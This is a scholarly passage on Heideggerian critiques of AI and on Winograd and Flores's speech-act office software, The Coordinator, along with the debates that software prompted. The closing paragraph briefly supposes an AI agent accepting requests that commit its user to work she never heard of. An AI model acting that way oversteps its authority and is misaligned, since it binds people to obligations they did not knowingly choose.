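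In his 2008 reply, Wheeler admitted that he had paid too little attention to this background, but he denied that representations as such cause the regress. He argued that it starts when a system's representations are free of context, because something else must then determine where they apply. The robot's maps don't need this, since the mechanism that makes them only steers the robot toward lights and around obstacles.

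He made the same point with Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which uses no representations. The cricket finds a mate by turning toward the side where her eardrum vibrates more strongly. Two nerve cells connect her ears to her movements, and their activity decays at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song. Other sounds don't make her turn, so she doesn't need to identify them and dismiss them as irrelevant.

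Wheeler is right that representations don't have to lead to a regress, and Salay similarly argues that Dreyfus's argument rules out only disembodied models of cognition. But what could matter in Wheeler's examples was fixed by evolution for the cricket and by engineers for the robot, much as it was fixed beforehand in Brooks's and Agre's systems. Wheeler recognized this, and distinguished the problem of acting well within a context from that of moving between contexts when nobody can list them all beforehand. For the second problem he looked to systems whose parts continually change one another's roles. His main example was GasNets, artificial neural networks in which simulated gases spread and alter how the neurons respond. Researchers had evolved them for simple homing and discrimination tasks, and Wheeler conceded that the evidence was far from decisive.

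By the end of the exchange, both men thought that moving between contexts depends on something like the constantly shifting brain activity Freeman described, and that this activity is not representational. They still disagreed about whether this activity also explains skilled action within a context. Neither could point to a machine that moved between contexts as people do.

### Does a machine need a human body?

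Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, accepted Dreyfus's claim that nobody could model a human body in enough detail, and added that nobody could do it for even the simplest organism. They denied that this made embodied AI a dead end, because a scientific model is supposed to help explain something, and an exact copy of a body might not explain why having a body makes things matter to its owner. They proposed looking for the minimal conditions under which anything matters to a system.

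Froese and Ziemke argue that sensors and motors are not enough. One researcher had given a robot two inputs labeled hunger and thirst. These influenced what it did, but only the designer regarded them as needs, and nothing was at stake for the robot. Froese and Ziemke require that a system produce and maintain itself, as a living cell does, and that it regulate its own activity in ways that keep it going.

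These ideas resemble the biology in Winograd and Flores's book, and the simplest explanation is that Froese and Ziemke also worked in Maturana's tradition. They said that the shortcomings they identified might not matter to an engineer. They wanted to explain natural minds better, whereas Dreyfus had discussed whether a machine could learn to act intelligently in our world.

### Language models

Large language models, which learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it, are a hard case for Dreyfus because they handle context without a human body or a model of one. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, a Heideggerian critique of machine learning, grants that they can pick out what is relevant without an infinite regress of rules. The mechanism is called attention. For each word or word fragment *i*, the model computes a score *s_ij* for every fragment *j* in the text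 that it can draw on, by multiplying two lists of numbers together. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

*a_ij* = exp(*s_ij*) / Σ_k exp(*s_ik*)

The higher a fragment's weight, the more it contributes to the model's representation of fragment *i*. Training has already set the numbers that produce the scores, so the model needs no further rule to decide which rule applies. It also doesn't have to find the relevant fragments before scoring them, because it scores every fragment in its context window. This avoids the regress of rules for applying rules, though partly by brute force.

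Language models support part of what Dreyfus said, because they learn what is relevant through experience rather than from frames written by programmers. They count against his stronger claim that giving representations any role leads to a dead end, since the lists of numbers inside them represent words and their meanings in context. They count most against his claim about bodies. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that people with bodies wrote the training text, so the models pick up human needs and culture indirectly. That is probably true, but it means that nobody had to build the detailed model of a body that Dreyfus considered both necessary and impossible.

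### Calculating and caring

Shakeri answers that a language model calculates relevance but doesn't care about anything. Care is Heidegger's name for the basic structure of human existence, in which a person's own life is at issue for her. Shakeri accepts that the engineering works and asks what the machine is doing when it performs a task. The objection therefore concerns understanding rather than performance. It may well be correct, but it can't be used to defend the argument that machines without human needs will fail to act intelligently.

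A model can assign 60% to one interpretation and 40% to another, but Shakeri also claims that it cannot recognize that a situation calls for commitment instead of probabilities, or that its goal is the wrong one to pursue. This claim seems to be about behavior, so one could test it. But if a model passed and Shakeri still discounted the result, saying the model wasn't really questioning its goal, then the claim would be about understanding after all.

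Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, make the riskier claim that the missing care affects performance by leading models to produce fluent falsehoods. Their example is a request to explain how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, who lived many centuries earlier. They argue that a person's sense of historical time rules this out at once, while a model may answer as if it were true because the words fit together. They admit that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake, but say that added checks only mask the defect. They also say that a model cannot decline to answer, because it must always produce another word. That doesn't follow, since the words it produces can reject the premise, as in "Aristotle never met Galileo". Their account would be more convincing if it identified errors that persist as models improve.

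Winograd and Flores are still cited in these arguments. Shakeri calls their account of software as ontological design foundational. Ontological design is the idea that designing tools also changes how people work and what they can be. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, count them among the forerunners of the view that computation alone cannot produce consciousness, which is again not a claim about performance. The book's practical warning about programs that fail at points their users cannot predict fits at least some language models. Ackermann and Emanuilov observe that a model that accepts the claim that Galileo taught Aristotle will often give the right dates for both men when asked for them directly.

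## Breakdown, conversation and commitment in the design of software

Winograd and Flores applied their ideas to office software rather than robots. They wanted tools to stay ready-to-hand and designers to anticipate breakdowns. In an office, a breakdown is often a forgotten promise or a request that two people understood differently, so they wanted software to help people keep track of what they had asked of one another and agreed to do.

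Winograd and Flores give a larger reason for caring about such software at the start of the book, where they write that "in designing tools we are designing ways of being". They called this idea ontological design. Flores, Graves, Hartfield and Winograd (1988) said that technology is the design of practices, such as word processing or electronic communication, and not of physical things. On this view, someone who designs an email program is also designing part of how an office works, whether she means to or not.

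### Work as requests and promises

Winograd (1987) set out the approach behind the software in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*. This perspective starts from the claim that people act through language, whereas designers more often start from the claim that people process information and make decisions. In his example, a nurse calls the hospital pharmacy, finds out which drugs it has, and orders one for a patient. A designer who thinks in terms of information will look at the drug database and the rules for choosing a drug, while one who takes the language/action perspective will look at the act of ordering and the conversation that follows until someone fills the order.

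The office software took its categories from the theory of speech acts. Searle had distinguished five things people can do with an utterance, and two of them matter most here. Speakers use directives, such as requests, to try to get the hearer to do something, and commissives, such as promises, to commit themselves to doing something. Flores turned to this theory because he thought Heidegger had described people's dealings with equipment precisely but had no equally precise account of their dealings with each other. The software therefore draws at least as much on Austin and Searle as on Heidegger. Flores had already developed its theory in his 1981 doctoral thesis, which the book later publicized.

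Winograd's longest example shows how designers might anticipate a breakdown. It comes from Kaasbøll's study of a Norwegian hospital ward, where nurses spent nearly four hours one morning going over the medication records together. Most of that time went on waiting for papers or dealing with interruptions. At most 30 minutes was effective paperwork, and only a minor part of that was updating and comparing the records. The nurses spent the rest of those 30 minutes in small conversations about what they found, such as a test someone had forgotten or a medicine that had not arrived. Automating the comparison would remove the occasion for these conversations, even though it would look like an obvious improvement. Winograd suggested that designers who noticed the conversations could provide for them in some other way. He did not test this, since nobody had built a system for the ward.

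### One request in The Coordinator

Flores's company, Action Technologies, which Winograd took a year's leave to help start, launched The Coordinator in 1986. It resembled an email program, but it grouped messages into conversations and kept track of where each conversation stood. Suppose Ana wants a report from Ben:

1. Ana chooses "Request" from a menu, and the program prompts her to type what she wants. She writes, "Can you send me that report we were talking about?" She can add a date for his reply, a date for finishing the job and a date for a reminder. She asks for the report by Wednesday.
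2. When Ben answers, the program lets him promise, decline or make a counteroffer. He offers to send it on Friday.
3. Ana can accept the new date, cancel her request or make another counteroffer. She accepts, and Ben is now committed.
4. The next time Ben answers, "Decline" has disappeared from his menu, because he has already made a commitment. He can still cancel, with or without making a new promise. On Friday he sends the report and chooses "Report-completion".
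5. Ana looks at the report. If she is satisfied, she declares it and the conversation is complete. If a chapter is missing, she can reject Ben's claim to have finished, and his promise is open again.

The last step matters because Ana and Ben may have had different ideas of what counted as the report. Winograd uses the term "conditions of satisfaction" for what would fulfill a request, and says that these conditions depend on how each person interprets the request.

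The program was not designed to understand the messages, which follows from the book's argument that programs lack the background people rely on. "Noon?" is a clear request between two colleagues who often have lunch together, and the program could handle it because the sender had labeled it as a request. Users could also send comments that left the state of the conversation unchanged, or promise to decide by Thursday whether they could do a job.

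The labeling let a user list all the conversations in which someone was waiting for her, or only those in which she had promised something. A colleague's offer of help, for example, would appear only in the first list, because she owed him an answer but had promised him nothing.

### How people received it

Winograd reported in 1989 that The Coordinator had more than ten thousand users. This shows that people would buy and install such a program, but not that they worked as its designers intended. Winograd and Flores wrote that participants in large software projects credited it with greatly improving their productivity. Johnson and colleagues in 1986 and Christine Bullen and John Bennett in 1990 studied the program in use and found that people used the parts that suited them and ignored others. People commonly use office software this way, but the finding is awkward for The Coordinator because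 its design was supposed to follow from the basic structure of cooperation.

strategy+business credits The Coordinator with influencing later software for groups, including Lotus Notes. Mitch Kapor, who founded Lotus, called the program "a real eye-opener" for its structured use of communication between people. This is good evidence that it impressed him, though it doesn't identify any feature of Notes that came from it.

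The book's influence on research is easier to establish, because one of its sharpest critics acknowledged it. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) wrote that Winograd and Flores had made speech act theory a dominant framework in computer-supported cooperative work, the field that studies how people use computers together, and she wanted the field to reconsider that framework.

### The argument about discipline

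Suchman argued that The Coordinator carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over its users. She presented her critique at a conference in 1993, and a journal published it the following year with Winograd's reply.

Her first reason was that the meaning of an utterance develops between speaker and hearer, as researchers who record and analyze real conversations had found. A speaker may change what she is saying halfway through because of how the other person reacts, but the Coordinator requires her to choose a category before she sends anything. In Winograd's own example, "It's time for lunch" can be a statement or a request, depending on who says it to whom. The speaker may prefer to leave that open, perhaps so that the other person can refuse without embarrassment.

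Suchman's second reason concerned power. The Coordinator records who promised what, and people can later use that record to call one another to account. She compared its categories with those in a lecture by the sociologist Harvey Sacks about teenagers and cars. Adults classed these young people as "teenagers", but they classed themselves as "hotrodders" and decided among themselves who qualified, which gave them back some control over who they were. She thought The Coordinator did the opposite, because it replaced the distinctions people already made at work with a standard set of categories from outside. She also pointed out that its designers had reported most success where users were relatively confident of their position and power, and she took this to mean that the program helped to reproduce an existing order.

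Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with a story about his grandfather, who ran a small business by putting money from sales in his pocket and taking money for purchases out of it. This worked until the business grew and he needed systematic records for himself and the tax authorities. Nobody could run a large company if each employee invented a private method of bookkeeping. Winograd argued that people who rarely meet likewise need a shared structure for their commitments. He said that he and Flores had wanted categories that were useful for building things, and had never wanted a complete account of human conversation.

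The comparison explains why a large organization needs some common records, but it answers Suchman's worry less well. Ana and Ben may honestly disagree about whether he kept his promise, whereas two bookkeepers can usually agree on how much money came in. It also doesn't settle who gets to read the record. An employee may reasonably object to her manager seeing every promise she has canceled, even if she accepts the categories.

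Winograd conceded that explicit commitments suit some situations better than others. He reported that the technology had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. Engineers who already fill in forms lose little when a program structures their requests, but researchers used to ordinary email may find it an imposition. He also agreed that nobody can successfully represent people's work without their participation. In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) answered him and the other commentators by restating the premise that people who design such systems are also designing organizational life. Winograd and Flores had made the same claim in their account of ontological design. The remaining disagreement was about who should do the designing, and Winograd had already moved toward her position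 by accepting the need for participation.

### Agre and Winograd on each other's designs

Agre's *Surveillance and capture* (1994) examined the same kind of software in terms of privacy. It contrasted the familiar fear of being watched with what Agre called capture, in which an organization rearranges people's activities so that computers can track them as they happen. The Coordinator fits this description well, because it can track a promise only after someone has labeled it as one. Agre considered capture a long-established practice in applied computing. If he was right, the program's basic technique was already familiar, though its philosophy was new to office software.

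Winograd expressed similar doubts about Agre in a version of his 1989 talk published in English in 1995. He thought Agre's programs offered a new kind of mechanism but kept AI's old aim of explaining behavior by mechanisms. Winograd accepted that Heidegger's analysis had influenced deictic representation, but noted that Agre's final argument for this kind of representation was that it needed only simple machinery.

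Agre later wrote that both of them were right, and that this discredited neither project. He regarded their technical work as small advances and the philosophical criticism as a separate contribution. This seems a fair verdict on The Coordinator. Someone could have programmed it without reading Heidegger, but it is hard to see why anyone would have given it those menus without the theory of speech acts.

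### Should designers ask the users?

In the 1989 talk, Winograd also described two other groups of designers who drew on Heidegger. John Whiteside led one of them at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Usability researchers typically brought people into a laboratory and timed them on a set task, such as correcting typing errors. Whiteside's group instead interviewed people at their workplaces about their own work, a method called contextual inquiry. The engineers told users how they interpreted what they saw and asked whether the interpretation was right, which they could not learn by watching alone.

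In one project, the word "control" came up in these discussions. The engineers tried the word on other users, who began using it to explain their experience. The engineers then adopted control as a central goal for the product and looked for ways to measure it. Winograd noticed that the group had mixed methods, finding the goal through interpretation and then giving it a measurable definition, as engineers usually do.

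The other group worked in Scandinavia on participatory design, in which the people who will use a system help to design it. They opposed the usual practice of writing a complete specification, handing it to programmers and installing the result. Pelle Ehn described the UTOPIA project, in which researchers and a Swedish graphic workers' union developed tools for producing newspapers. A computer expert lacks the background that a graphic worker has from years of practice. Ehn thought designers could make up for this by learning something of the trade, or by having the workers use their skill directly in the design process, for instance by trying out mock-ups and prototypes.

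Ehn also found a more positive use for breakdowns. A new tool should fit the work people already do, but if nothing disturbs that work, they may not see how it could be different. A mock-up can create a small breakdown on purpose, while the design is still easy to change.

Both groups acknowledged Heidegger. Whiteside and a colleague wrote that their work rested on him, and Ehn combined him with Wittgenstein and Marx. The texts Winograd quotes date from 1988 and 1989, so *Understanding Computers and Cognition* could have been among their sources, but he presents them as examples of Heidegger's influence and does not claim that the book led either group to Heidegger. The book's influence also cannot explain the union's role in UTOPIA, which came from a political commitment to the workers.

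In a 1981 paper with Juan Ludlow, Flores called it a mistake to model a design on what users want, whether designers learn this by interviewing people or observing them. He also rejected the idea that the criteria for a good design will emerge from trial and error. He argued that users do not choose how requests and promises work, so a designer has to understand that structure before she knows what to ask them.

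This has some merit, because people are often unaware of patterns in their own work. But it fits poorly with the book's claim that nobody can make the whole human background explicit. If so, designers have good reason to involve the people who have that background. Flores could answer that his theory covers only the general form of a request and leaves its content to the users. But the form also caused trouble, as Winograd found with the researchers in the telecommunications laboratory. By 1994 Action Technologies was selling a graphical tool meant to let people help describe their own work, and Winograd said that experiences like those behind participatory design had strongly influenced its methods.

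Jones (2009) describes the language/action perspective as one of three parallel traditions of conversation in design, all influenced by the same circle of systems theorists. The other two were the design theorist Horst Rittel's work on argumentation and a school of structured group dialogue. A later method that treats design as a conversation may therefore have come from any of the three.

### Winograd as a teacher of design

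Winograd helped create Stanford's program in human-computer interaction in 1991. He meant it mainly to prepare master's students to do good work in industry, rather than to produce the next big research result. In 1996 he edited *Bringing Design to Software* with three colleagues, including Hartfield, who had written about The Coordinator with Winograd and Flores. Many developers turned to the book, according to strategy+business.

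Some of the book's ideas survived in Winograd's teaching. He used "fluency" to mean much the same thing as readiness-to-hand, comparing a good interface to a language one speaks without thinking about verbs and tenses. He also asked designers what world they were creating for the person using their system, which is ontological design in plainer words. The magazine strategy+business quotes Adam Cheyer, who developed Apple's voice assistant Siri, as saying that Winograd's move away from AI got him thinking about helping people instead of replacing them. This is direct evidence of Winograd's influence, but not necessarily of the book's, since a student or colleague could learn such ideas from him without reading it.

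Winograd founded the Hasso Plattner Institute of Design at Stanford, usually called the d.school, with David Kelley of the design firm IDEO and colleagues from several departments. The school is best known for teaching students to observe and interview users, build rough prototypes and try them out. IDEO already worked this way, and the methods are close to those Flores had rejected in 1981. The book helps explain why Winograd wanted to teach design, but the school's methods more likely came from IDEO.

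### Ontological design and AI agents

The idea of ontological design has recently returned to AI. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's fear that people will forget how to run their own civilization as machines take over more of the work. Rousse thinks they could also lose the ability to care about things, which he treats as a set of skills. To care, people have to notice what matters to them, put it into words, and commit themselves to it without any guarantee of success. They also have to coordinate their commitments with other people, and here Rousse relies on Winograd and Flores's account of requests and promises. If AI agents arrange people's meetings, write their messages and follow up on their tasks, people will get less practice in making promises and sorting out misunderstandings.

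The book certainly influenced Rousse's paper, which cites it and thanks Flores and Winograd for conversations that shaped the paper. Rousse gives reasons to expect these skills to decline but no measurements showing that they do, and people can hand over some of the work without obvious harm. The Coordinator, for example, supplied the sentence "I promise to do as you request", and Winograd reported that a surprising number of messages needed nothing more. But the user had still read the request and chosen to make the promise, whereas an AI agent with permission to accept requests could commit its user to work she has never heard of.
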